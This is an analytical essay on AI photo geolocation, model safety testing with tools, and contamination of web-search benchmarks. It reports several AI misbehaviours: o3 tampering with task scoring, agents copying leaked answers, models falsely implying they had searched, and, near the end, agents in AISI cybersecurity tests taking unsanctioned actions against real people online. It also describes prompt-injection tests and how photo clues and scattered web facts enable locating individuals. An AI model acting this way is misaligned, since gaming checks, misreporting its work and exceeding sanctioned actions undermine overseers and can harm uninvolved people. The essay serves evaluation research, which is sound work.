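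Alexander tried to rule out such shortcuts. He took one image from Street View and the rest from his own unpublished photos. He pasted screenshots into a drawing program and saved them again to remove the metadata, and he flipped every picture left to right to make it harder to match. All but one of the places were more than a thousand miles from where he was. He also used Piper's long prompt, which she had built by asking o3 after each mistake how it could have avoided it.

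Two of the results astonished Alexander. For a featureless plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico, o3 named the correct region, though its exact point was about 110 miles off. For some rocks and a home-made flag on a mountainside, it correctly answered that the spot was in Nepal, within 8 km of Gorak Shep, a village near Everest. It then failed to locate a college dorm room, a close-up of a lawn and his old house in Michigan, which it placed in Minnesota. It identified a brown patch of the Mekong as the Ganges, with the Mekong as its fourth guess. Alexander had chosen pictures that he expected to be nearly impossible, so the misses aren't strong evidence about ordinary photos, and we can't tell from the two hits how often o3 would repeat them.

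Alexander's readers supplied some of the missing data, which he collected in a second post for Astral Codex Ten. One reader ran o3 on ten photos with the same prompt. It came within about 3 km on four, but was at least 230 km out on the other six, and it placed a scene from central Illinois in Japan. The median error was about 255 km. That reader concluded that o3 was good at tourist spots, where people have taken and posted many pictures. Another found that it did badly on streets in Siberia. Alexander thought the tourist-spot rule was the best rule of thumb anyone had offered, and it held up when he tried more mountains, as o3 recognised the slopes of Mount Fuji but not those of Mount Olympus.

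One reader also criticized the Nepal guess, arguing that Everest is the first place anyone would think of for a flag planted among high rocks. Alexander replied that o3 had reasoned about the trail to Everest's base camp, which includes Gorak Shep and runs very close to Kala Pattar, the mountain he was hiking. That is more specific than "Everest", but both could be right, since a good guess about where people plant flags also helps locate a photograph.

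The computer scientist Daniel Kang raised a more basic objection. OpenAI trains its reasoning models on large numbers of problems whose answers a program can check. A photo with known coordinates is such a problem, so Kang argued that o3 had probably been trained on geolocation directly rather than gaining the skill as a by-product. But Alexander noted that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which he would expect to have had less of this training, did almost as well as the reasoning models on DeepGuessr, a public benchmark. GPT-4.1 also scored close to o3 on DoxBench. This is decent evidence that most of the skill doesn't depend on special training, though such training may have added something. The older o1 came first on DeepGuessr, ahead of o3, and Google's Gemini came first on another benchmark, GeoBench.

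Users took about a day to discover that o3 could locate photographs, which anyone could test with a phone and a holiday photo. BGR reported the skill the day after the release, and Willison had published his own trial by 26 April. Piper's later post showed how hard a photo o3 could handle, and it made such an impression that later accounts sometimes treat it as the discovery. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, for example, mistakenly writes in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* that o3 had been out for two weeks before her post without anyone noticing its skill.

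### Goedecke's test of 200 photos

Goedecke's date is wrong, but in 2026 he ran the test that had been missing. He collected 200 images from three public photo sites, mostly roads and landscapes with a dozen indoor scenes, and checked that they had no metadata. He ran o3 on them twice, once with a plain request to think carefully about the location and once with Piper's prompt. Then he ran two newer OpenAI models with the plain request.

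| | Median error | Average error | Within 25 km | Within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, plain prompt | 83 km | 441 km | 58 of 200 | 109 of 200 |
| o3, Piper's prompt | 102 km | 482 km | 59 of 200 | 99 of 200 |
| GPT-5.4, plain prompt | 163 km | 639 km | 26 of 200 | 74 of 200 |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 157 km | 646 km | 39 of 200 | 77 of 200 |

The famous prompt didn't help, though it may not have hurt either, since a gap of ten photos out of 200 could easily be chance. Goedecke explains that many people came to believe in it because o3 was already good at the task, so anyone who tried the prompt saw good answers and credited the prompt. Asking the model after each mistake what to add to the prompt makes this worse, because models readily generate false explanations for their errors and then confirm that the fix worked. Alexander had cited the prompt as a reason Sam Patterson's match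 against o3 might understate the model's ability, but that argument now looks weak.

Goedecke doesn't state whether o3 had any tools in the test. Piper's prompt tells the model to stop after its first analysis and ask the user for permission to search, but an automated run with one question and one answer would have no user to give permission. The test may therefore have covered only the first half of her method, and it can't show whether the prompt improves o3's use of search.

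The photos were also public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, with their locations. Goedecke argues that the models would then have done better than they did, and that comparing the models is still useful. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because one model could have memorised more of these photos than another.

### Did the skill fade?

The newer models were clearly worse than o3 on Goedecke's photos. GPT-5.4 placed fewer than half as many as o3 within 25 km, a difference too large to be luck on 200 photos. GPT-5.5 came closer to o3 on that measure, but the gap is still hard to explain by chance.

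Bellingcat had seen something similar a year earlier, in June 2025, when it tested a range of models on 25 holiday photos taken by its staff. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the small model set to think for longer, clearly did best. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* notes that o3 and both versions of o4-mini beat Google Lens, which investigators commonly use. Two months later, after OpenAI had released GPT-5, Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models, scoring each answer from 0 to 10. It dropped five photos because it had since published them. Goedecke used public images, so that precaution wasn't possible.

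GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Bellingcat called GPT-5 a "considerable downgrade" from o4-mini-high, even in its more thorough Thinking and Pro modes. One photo showed a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most older models had named the right country but chosen Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, while GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro both put the beach in France. Only Google's AI Mode, a search product that runs on a version of Gemini 2.5, named Noordwijk. AI Mode also ranked first overall, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, so the product built around a model can affect performance as much as the model itself.

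OpenAI's newer models did better on other tests. GPT-5 slightly outperformed o3 on DoxBench, and GPT-5.4 came third on one of Mao and colleagues' sets of Street View locations. DoxBench used urban Californian photos and no tools, whereas Bellingcat used 20 photos from around the world and the ordinary ChatGPT product. A model could easily get better at locating Californian neighbourhoods while getting worse at locating Dutch beaches. OpenAI's models probably did get worse at some kinds of photo, including rural landscapes, but the evidence doesn't justify concluding that they lost the skill.

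GPT-5 may have located photos less accurately than o3 because it spent less time thinking. GIJN reports that it answered faster and seemed to give up accuracy for speed. If that were the only cause, users might recover the capability by making the model think for longer. Bellingcat tried the slower modes and they didn't restore the lost accuracy, although it ran Pro on only the five hardest photos. Another possibility is that o3's training included something that OpenAI later dropped, which would fit Kang's suspicion. OpenAI hasn't explained the change, so outsiders can't tell which of these causes was responsible.

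OpenAI may not have noticed that its newer models had become worse at locating photographs. Developers watch for losses on the benchmarks they care about, and a skill that nobody set out to train usually has no benchmark, so it can appear or disappear between versions without anyone deciding that it should. Investigators who relied on o4-mini-high found out only when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT and the replacement did worse. The decline is good news for people worried about stalkers, but the next release could reverse it. Goedecke's test took him about six hours and cost $15, and repeating it on a new model would cost even less. His comparison stops at GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether GPT-6 Astra and its successors are better or worse than o3 at locating photographs.

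## What do developers test when a model gains tools, and when do they reuse old results?

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) shows what a developer tests when it expects a tool to create new risks. It covers deep research, a ChatGPT feature for long research tasks that searches the web, reads pages, images and PDFs, and answers a user's question with a cited report. The feature ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had optimised for browsing, and OpenAI ran extra tests because of the browsing. The card, published seven weeks before o3's release, also explains how harmless-looking facts can add up to a privacy risk.

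### The deep research privacy test

Someone who combines several web pages may be able to work out where a woman who has never been in the news lives and when she is out, even if each page reveals little. For example, a running club might list her name and town in its race results, a school newsletter might thank her for running a stall every Saturday, and a planning notice might link her surname to a street.

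OpenAI applied this reasoning to deep research. A person's addresses, phone numbers, interests, past activities and family relationships are often scattered over many sites, and together they can give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of that person's life. A patient stranger could always do the searching by hand, but deep research makes it easier because it can gather facts from many sources and reason about them, the same skill that makes it useful in finance or science.

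To test its safeguards, OpenAI wrote 55 prompts by hand and generated 200 more synthetically. It scored how well the answers followed its policies on personal data, with 1 as a perfect score, and compared the launched version with one it calls "rails free".

| | Launched version | "Rails free" version |
|---|---|---|
| 55 handwritten prompts | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 200 synthetic prompts | 0.98 | 0.78 |

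If each prompt either passes or fails, the launched version failed about 2 of the handwritten prompts and 4 of the synthetic ones, while the "rails free" version failed about 17 and 44. The safeguards clearly reduced failures, but OpenAI doesn't define "rails free", so outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from new training, filters around the model, or both. Two failures in 55 handwritten prompts are compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 12% on such prompts.

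OpenAI had long trained its models to refuse requests for private information, such as a private person's home address, even when the information is online. For deep research, it updated its policies and added new training data. It also added a system-level blocklist, which can work even when the model fails to refuse. OpenAI doesn't describe what is on the list. After launch, it monitored the product for abuse.

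Refusal training is weak here because a refusal usually responds to a single request, while the harm, by OpenAI's own reasoning, comes from combining facts. A user who asks about race results in one conversation and planning notices in another may never ask for anything that looks private. Monitoring could in principle connect the two conversations, but OpenAI gives no figures for how often it does.

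The privacy test also doesn't measure how complete a profile deep research can build. To measure that, developers could recruit volunteers, switch off the safeguards, ask the system to find out all it can about each person, and have the volunteers mark the results. The closest test in the card is PersonQA, a set of questions about people that OpenAI uses to measure how often models make things up. Deep research answered 86% correctly, compared with 55% for o1 and 50% for GPT-4o. Some of its supposed errors were correct answers newer than the answer key. For example, it might correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the key listed.

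OpenAI presents this result as evidence that deep research hallucinates less, but it is also decent evidence that browsing makes a model much better at finding facts about individuals. The 86% probably wouldn't hold for private people, who have less written about them online.

o3 could browse the web too, but its system card doesn't repeat the test on 255 prompts. OpenAI instead reports perfect scores for o3 on refusing requests in two categories of sensitive personal data. Nor did the company extend its reasoning about scattered facts to photographs, although the small clues in a holiday photo can add up in the same way. OpenAI's description of the risk covers information about people that is already online, and doesn't mention clues in a picture that the user supplies.

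### Other tests that browsing made necessary

A model that browses also reads text written by strangers, some of whom may want to control it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or another source, hoping that the model will follow them instead of the user's. OpenAI tested five such attacks on deep research. One was designed to make it answer "hacked", and another to make it recommend a particular website.

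OpenAI ran each attack in a text-only version and a multimodal version, which makes this one of the few published tests to combine web access with more than one modality. Before OpenAI added its defences, about 30 of 986 text-only attempts (3%) and about 18 of 161 multimodal attempts (11%) succeeded. The multimodal samples were small, but all five attacks succeeded more often in that version, so a developer that tested only text would have underestimated the problem. After OpenAI added the defences, one attempt succeeded in each version. OpenAI expects some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test set.

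The company also limited the tools. Deep research can't open web addresses that it has made up, so an attacker can't get it to leak a user's secret key by having it put the key in a link. Its Python tool has no internet access and runs in the same closed environment that GPT-4o used. These limits are more reliable than refusals because they don't depend on the model detecting an attack.

### Tests with and without browsing

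OpenAI ran many of its tests of deep research both with and without browsing. It also tested a research version without the additional safety training, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities.

The research version with browsing comes closest to what an attacker could get after bypassing the model's refusals. It scored 62% on virology questions, while the launched version with browsing scored 55%. Refusals probably explain much of the gap, though the two versions also differed in other parts of their training. The questions had never been published, so the model couldn't look up the answers. OpenAI says browsing helped by giving the model useful background information.

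On most of the other tests for severe risks, browsing added little.

| Test of deep research | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge of biology | 68% | 72% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 27% | 28% |
| Hazardous knowledge of biology | 87% | 90% |
| Fixing real software problems | 68% | 68% |
| Machine-learning competitions | 11% | 11% |

OpenAI's text gives the two tacit-knowledge scores in the opposite order from the table but calls the difference an uplift from browsing, so the table's order is probably right. Browsing raised scores on published hacking puzzles by much more, mainly because the model found solutions online.

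Tacit knowledge is what people learn from doing laboratory work and rarely write down. OpenAI designed the questions to require hands-on experience, contacts in the field, or tracking down a paper's authors, which browsing might help with. On this kind of test, OpenAI found the 7% uplift from browsing for o3 and none for o4-mini.

The difference between o3 and o4-mini could be real, but the test is too small to establish it. It has 60 questions according to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, and if it was the same size in 2025, 7% is only about four questions. OpenAI's published error margins reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts at the same questions, but not how much the result would change with different questions. If the difference is real, one possible explanation is that only the larger model knew what to search for. This would fit the geolocation results, in which models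 couldn't search usefully until they had noticed something specific.

Testing a model with browsing and without refusals can change the conclusion, even when browsing alone adds little. The median expert scored 42% on the laboratory protocol test. OpenAI reports that the only version of o3 or o4-mini to beat that score was the helpful-only o3 with browsing. If the company had tested only without browsing, or tested only the launch candidates, it would have found no model that beat the median expert.

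By 2026, refusals were hiding even more of what models could do. GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, well below the 80% that experts reach when their most common answer is counted. Because Astra refused 16 of the questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as correct, which came to 90%. The true figure is probably in between, since Astra wouldn't necessarily have answered all 16 correctly. Helpful-only versions don't fully solve this problem, because they can score lower than the normal version. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the normal version 0.40, so OpenAI reported the higher score.

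Developers also have to decide which tests to run with browsing. OpenAI switched it off for two tests of manipulation, including one in which deep research plays a con artist who tries to get money out of GPT-4o, because it said these tests are conversations that don't require outside information. That is true of the con artist test, since GPT-4o has no personal details online to look up, but a human victim does. OpenAI says in the same card that real persuasion risks depend partly on how well the content is personalised. Testing without browsing could therefore miss the danger described in the privacy section, in which a model gathers personal details that someone then misuses.

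### When a new product inherits an old assessment

A developer may decide that a new product is similar enough to an old one to reuse the old test results. OpenAI did this in 2023, when it added image input to GPT-4 and applied GPT-4's assessments on weapons and self-replication to the new version, GPT-4V. It did so again in May 2025 for Operator, in which a model controls a web browser by looking at the page, clicking and typing.

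OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model behind Operator with a version of o3. In an addendum to the o3 card, OpenAI (2025) explains that the new model inherits o3's rating of "Below High" in all three categories of severe risk because it had very little additional training and no direct access to a coding environment. The additional training included examples of when to refuse and when to ask the user for confirmation. As a check, OpenAI ran its biology tests on the new model and found that it did worse than o3.

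There is a good case for reusing old results, because full testing is expensive and some tests take a very long time. One test in the deep research card gives a model 24 hours for each of 75 machine-learning competitions, or up to 1,800 hours for a single pass. If a developer had to repeat every test for each new product, it might test less thoroughly or stop reporting small changes. Rerunning only the biology tests was also sensible, because OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of the High threshold in biology, so a small gain could have changed the rating.

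The argument against reusing the old result is that the tools had changed. The earlier assessment covered o3 with its own set of tools, while Operator could click and type on live websites. OpenAI reasonably points out that Operator had no coding environment, but some websites let visitors write and run code in the browser. Unless OpenAI blocked such sites, the lack of a coding environment may have limited Operator less than it sounds. The addendum gives no new hacking results that could settle the question.

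Developers can more safely reuse a finding that a model can do something dangerous than a finding that it can't. A new tool is unlikely to take an ability away, but it may supply what the model was missing. So OpenAI couldn't safely have reused GPT-4V's reassuring geolocation result for o3.

Reusing the underlying model's ratings is easier to defend for OpenAI's dots, which launched in September 2026. Dots are agents that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra, each with its own cloud computer and browser, and they can follow up by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI carried over Astra's ratings of Critical for hacking and High for biology. Critical is the highest rating in the company's framework, so no new tool could make the hacking rating too low. High is below Critical, so tools that let a model work longer with less supervision could still matter for the biology rating.

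### Safeguards need new tests too

New tools can change a model's behaviour even if its underlying ability stays the same. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it reran many more tests of behaviour than of capability for both Operator and dots.

Most of the Operator results were reassuring. The o3 version of Operator resisted common jailbreaks as well as o3 did, and it refused every test request to search for sensitive personal data. On the tests for disallowed content, it scored lower than o3 in three categories, two of them by a single percentage point. In the third, which OpenAI calls semi-restricted personal data, 92% of Operator's answers were acceptable, compared with 100% of o3's. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts were in that category, so the drop may represent only a few answers. But if OpenAI had reused o3's refusal scores for Operator, nobody outside the company would have seen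 the drop.

The results for dots show a larger effect. OpenAI gave them sequences of related tasks in which what they were allowed to do kept changing, often without the user saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs included a moderate breach, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, the figure for the same model was 19.7%. Testing Astra on one task at a time would have missed this increase.

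Other safeguards transferred well. OpenAI's filters blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and attack simulation in dots, the same share as in Codex, its coding product. In a simulation, dots also received 16,600 malicious emails among about twice as many harmless ones, and none of the attacks succeeded. Some of an old product's safety results can therefore hold for a new product, but the developer usually has to test the new product to find out which ones.

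### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2026

By 2026, developers were testing models with tools much more often, though mostly to see whether the models would do dangerous work or misbehave. One of OpenAI's biology tests gives GPT-6 Astra a Python environment, web search and data on 5,000 variants of a virus that scientists use to carry genes. Astra has to predict how well another 1,100 variants will package. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, below OpenAI's warning threshold of 0.600. Leaving the tools on makes sense when the aim is to estimate what an attacker could do. But readers can't tell from a single score with every tool on how much the search contributed.

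OpenAI also gave models tasks that normally need a search tool, made the tool unavailable, and checked whether their answers mentioned this. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it in 77.8% of cases, and Astra in 1.6%. When comparing results with and without tools, testers who rely on a model's own account of its work could believe that it had searched when it hadn't, as may have happened when Gemini described consulting maps in Zhang and Cheng's study.

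The Astra card includes two kinds of image test relevant to combined abilities. One checks whether Astra responds safely to disallowed requests that mix text and pictures. The other measures ability with virology questions, some of which include an image. Astra got 56% of those completely right, compared with 31% for an expert at roughly the 80th percentile. Neither test measures how precisely Astra can work out where a holiday photo was taken, because that request is normally allowed and has nothing to do with virology.

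The card covers privacy in its tests of office work. OpenAI put Astra in realistic email, messaging and browsing software and checked for unintended outcomes, including the disclosure of private data. Astra disclosed data in 4.3% of the relevant cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 14.1%. Instructions about when to ask for confirmation helped Sol but made almost no difference to Astra, which disclosed data in 4.5% of cases with them. These tests measure whether an agent protects the information it can access at work. A stranger in a photo faces a different risk, because the user may want information about them and the model may find it by doing what the user asked.

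Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports tests of whether people could misuse the model as a coding or computer-use agent, and whether malicious instructions could hijack it while it was coding, using a computer or browsing. Four benchmarks, including BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, measured agentic search, in which a model carries out its own research. The card lists image benchmarks separately, although one of them, OSWorld 2.0, requires both vision and tools because the model has to use a computer.

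The card is more than 190 pages long, and its table of contents has no heading for privacy or geolocation, though tests of either could be part of a broader category, such as harmful requests. The meaning of a score also depends on which version of the model produced it. Anthropic says it tests the final version with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise, so a low score could mean either that Opus 5 lacks an ability or that it declined to use it. Anthropic distinguished between these explanations in its test of running online influence campaigns by reporting results for two versions. The helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run a campaign alone, and the normal version refused.

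### When do the rules call for new tests?

Anthropic commits to testing its models regularly against set thresholds under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for catastrophic risks. It publishes a system card with each new model and, on a separate schedule, Risk Reports that cover all of its current models. Anthropic acknowledges that risks change as companies use models in new settings. But if Anthropic gave an existing model a new tool, the change might not appear in a published assessment until the next Risk Report.

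Anthropic may also skip uplift trials, which are expensive and measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help, when a new model doesn't advance the frontier of capability, reasoning that a trial probably wouldn't change the assessment. It can be difficult to judge whether a model advances the frontier. On Anthropic's automated tests for chemical and biological risks, for example, Opus 5 did about as well as the company's stronger model, Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better. Anthropic used additional evidence to conclude that Mythos 5 was still ahead, and that Opus 5 therefore didn't cross the threshold for helping to create novel weapons.

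This is similar to inheritance, except that the comparison is with a more capable model instead of an earlier version of the same one. It works only if the two models have similar tools. If Opus 5 had a specialised tool that Mythos 5 lacked, its lower general capability would be weaker evidence of what it could do in that area.

Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which documents how it meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI published new assessments for both Operator and dots even though neither was a wholly new model, so its reporting doesn't wait for the next major release. For both, OpenAI chose which earlier results to reuse.

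The Operator addendum suggests that adding a missing tool is a better trigger for new tests than releasing a new model. OpenAI gave the lack of a coding environment as one reason for keeping the old rating, so adding one should reopen the question. Whenever a model fails to show a capability, developers could record what stopped it and retest when a new tool might remove the obstacle. For example, OpenAI might have recorded that GPT-4V could name the city but couldn't enlarge a sign or look up a café. It would then have had a specific reason to test geolocation again before giving o3 both abilities.

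## Why does access to the live web make test results hard to read?

If a model repeats an old test with web search switched on, its score may be inflated by contamination, meaning that it finds the test's answers online. But testing it without search leaves out help that users will have, such as the tools that roughly doubled the number of American street photos o3 located exactly.

A model that browses can find the answers during a test, as OpenAI explained when it released deep research, so it is no longer enough for developers to keep test questions out of the training data. To be safe from contamination, a test needs answers that are nowhere on the public internet.

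### From copied answers to ordinary research

OpenAI uses capture-the-flag exercises to illustrate the problem. In these hacking puzzles, the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a secret string, called the flag. People publish solutions to many of these puzzles, so a model may find one online, copy the flag and get full marks without breaking into anything. The tester then can't tell whether the model could break into a system that nobody has written about.

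Other cases are harder to classify. A model may come across part of a solution, or the puzzle's source code, without looking for it. It still has to finish the attack, but someone else has done some of the work, and there is no obvious rule for how much credit the model should get. A model may also search for the solution and find only a write-up of a different puzzle. OpenAI doesn't count this as contamination, which seems right, because a real attacker could also learn from old puzzles. So the tester has to check what the model found, not just what it searched for.

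A contaminated score can still be useful if it is low, because finding answers online would normally raise it. OpenAI included contaminated attempts in its most generous estimate of deep research's hacking ability, and the model still fell short of the High threshold, so contamination is unlikely to have hidden a dangerous result. If that estimate had crossed the threshold, OpenAI would have had to work out which successes were genuine.

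### When looking things up is the capability

In geolocation tests, the tester often wants to measure how well the model looks things up. A stalker would want a model that can find the café's page and copy its address, or work out a woman's street from scattered web pages, so blocking those pages would spoil the test. Blocking does help in a hacking test, where the model could otherwise copy the flag from a web page instead of hacking the system to get it.

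Geolocation tests can still be contaminated. Suppose a tester uses a photo from a public web page that lists its coordinates. A model with image search might find the page and copy the coordinates. That would be a fair success if the test is meant to cover photos that are already public, but it would be poor evidence of whether the model could locate a photo from someone's private account.

One way to decide is to ask whether the page would exist in the real situation that the test represents. The café would have a page even if nobody had tested a model on it, but there would be no answer key online for a private holiday photo. By this standard, the unpublished iPhone photos in DoxBench suit a test with live search better than Goedecke's 200 public ones do.

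The same distinction applies to BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of 1,266 questions that test how well models find information on the web. Models are supposed to search for the answers, but they can also reach them in ways the benchmark's designers didn't intend, such as by finding a page that leaks them. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released the month before. Using an improved detection process, Anthropic had found three more questions that the model had answered in an unintended way. It marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

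Anthropic took a different approach with a second set-up, in which a coordinating agent gives research tasks to other agents. After the new process flagged 11 of the set-up's answers, Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Opus 4.6 still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. When Anthropic did the same for the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, that model still got 5 of 11 flagged questions right.

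These corrections are tiny, but the reruns show that marking every flagged answer wrong is too harsh. Across the two tests, the models could answer 13 of the 22 flagged questions without the leaks. According to OpenAI, METR made a similar choice when it found o3 tampering with the scoring of some tasks, and counted the successful attempts as zero. A zero is a reasonable penalty on a leaderboard, but it could be misleading in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly.

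### How often do models find the answers?

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, measured how often three search agents from Perplexity retrieved copies of the test they were taking from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts, the agents did this for about 3.4% of questions. In one case, an agent calculated an answer itself, found a different answer in a copy of the test, and gave that one instead.

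The agents were more accurate on the questions with leaked answers, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leaks raised the overall exam score by only about half a point.

Perplexity's deep research agent roughly tripled its score on the exam when it could search, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a modest part of the gain. Some of the remaining gain may also have come from finding the answers online, because papers, blogs and other sites may contain them too.

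Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks across the whole web. They ran an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions and had another language model check whether the pages the agent opened gave away the answer. The last column of the table shows the share of questions for which the pages gave away the answer.

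| Question set | Score without search | Score with search | Leaked answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

On MedXpertQA, search raised the agent's score by 12 points, although the agent found leaked answers to less than 1% of the questions. Most of that gain must have come from something else, presumably useful medical information. The MedMCQA result is less clear, since the agent found leaked answers to almost a quarter of the questions. It still got about 85% of the remaining questions right, so search probably helped there too, but Wang and colleagues don't report how it did on those questions without search.

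They conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, citing Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on the 77 with no sign of a leak. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points. The other questions may have differed in difficulty from those 77.

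The effect of a leak also depends on what the agent finds. Wang and colleagues distinguish search results that point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source but no answer, and pages that contain both question and answer. Only the pages with answers reliably helped. On MedQA, the agent's current answer was correct 8% of the time just before it found such a page and 90% of the time just after, though the 8% counts every turn without an answer as wrong. This is mildly reassuring about partial leaks, but half a solution to a hacking puzzle may help an agent much more than the text of a medical question without its answer.

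Finding a leaked answer doesn't help a model that already knows it. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so those 60 leaks can't have added much. Han and colleagues saw something similar on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where scores barely changed whichever sites they blocked. Testers therefore need to measure separately how often a model finds leaked answers and how much those answers raise its score.

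Answers to older tests are especially likely to be online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a check of 513 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A single web search with the opening words of the question returned the text of the correct answer for 25% of them. Some of those matches may be coincidences, since a short answer can appear on an unrelated page. When much of the question's wording also had to appear, the figure was 14%.

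### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to block the sites that contain answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked any web address that matched one of 27 patterns. The patterns cover all of Hugging Face, several websites where students share answers, and individual papers, news articles and social media posts. But Hugging Face also holds a lot of legitimate material that a model could read in normal use, so blocking it makes the test less realistic. A model can also still find copies of the answers at addresses that the patterns don't cover.

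Anthropic therefore also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript and flag suspected lookups. Staff checked the flagged transcripts and marked the confirmed cases wrong. This first pass missed three cases, which Anthropic found later with a better process. Wang and colleagues compared their detector with human reviewers on the Medbullets questions, and the detector caught 83% of the leaks. Detection also needs a full record of what the model read. Companies that sell research agents often show outsiders only the final report and a list of sources, so independent testers may not be able to do this check properly.

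A third approach is to write new questions and never publish them. OpenAI treats such tests as its gold standard, and some of its tests for severe risks have never been online. But writing new questions takes experts' time, and outsiders can't inspect them to check their quality. Private questions can also leak, and Han and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload a public copy. If the test is run with live search, the model may also send parts of the questions to a search engine.

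Some testers instead restrict the search to pages from before a certain date. This is common when they test forecasting on past events, where the model mustn't see what happened next. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues checked the date filters of two search engines in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. The filtered results directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

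They also measured how much this helped a model, using the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the probability that a forecaster gave an event and what happened, counted as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with leak-free documents and 0.10 with leaky ones. A forecaster would score 0.24 by giving the true outcome a 51% chance every time, and 0.10 by giving it about 68%. So the leaks made a model that was barely better than guessing look quite good at forecasting.

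### Why a rerun is a different test

If a tester repeats a web test six months later, the questions may be the same, but some pages will have disappeared, new ones will have appeared and search engines will have changed their rankings. The right answers can change too, as they did for some of OpenAI's questions about people.

The test itself can also cause some of these changes. When a benchmark becomes popular, people discuss its questions online, and later models can find the discussions. Han and colleagues limited Perplexity's agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the agents did worse than with unrestricted search. Perplexity's filter misses some pages, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that pages published after the release were helping. A model tested in 2026 could therefore beat one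 tested in 2025 partly because more of the answers were online.

Famous geolocation photos have the same problem. Articles about Kelsey Piper's beach photo name the beach, so giving the photo to a new model with search may test whether the model can find those articles.

The number of leaked answers also depends on the search engine. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to draw on selected sources such as medical journals, returned no leaked answers to the 100 MedQA questions. But it returned leaked answers to 78% of questions from PubMedQA, which are drawn from journal abstracts. A tester who used only MedQA would have concluded that Valyu's search was safe from contamination.

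The model may answer the same question differently on a second run even if nothing on the web has changed. Some of the answers that became wrong in Anthropic's reruns might therefore have changed by chance. Opus 4.6 got about 13% of BrowseComp questions wrong in that set-up, so one or two failures in 11 would be unsurprising even if the leaks had made no difference. Anthropic could have separated chance from the effect of the leaks by running each question several times, with and without the leaked pages.

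For a fair comparison, testers should run the old and new models in the same period with the same search tool, and repeat each question. They should also save the queries and pages, as Wang and colleagues recommend, so that others can check what the model found. Han and colleagues published their complete logs, which let others audit the result but not reproduce it exactly.

### When a test reaches real people

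Live access can also harm people uninvolved in the test. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that models had acted on real outside systems during tests.

AISI found that in 10 of its 122 runs of cybersecurity challenges, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the tests involved seven models, but 17 of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

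AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters, so the agents hadn't escaped from a closed system. Both choices make sense in a capability test, but together they left little to stop an agent that went beyond its task.

The activity started on 25 July, but AISI's security team didn't notice the unusual data transfers until 28 July. The team then contained the incident within about an hour. The 10 runs are 8% of the total, which is high for something that should never happen. That figure isn't an estimate of how often these models would do this in ordinary products, where the filters are on.

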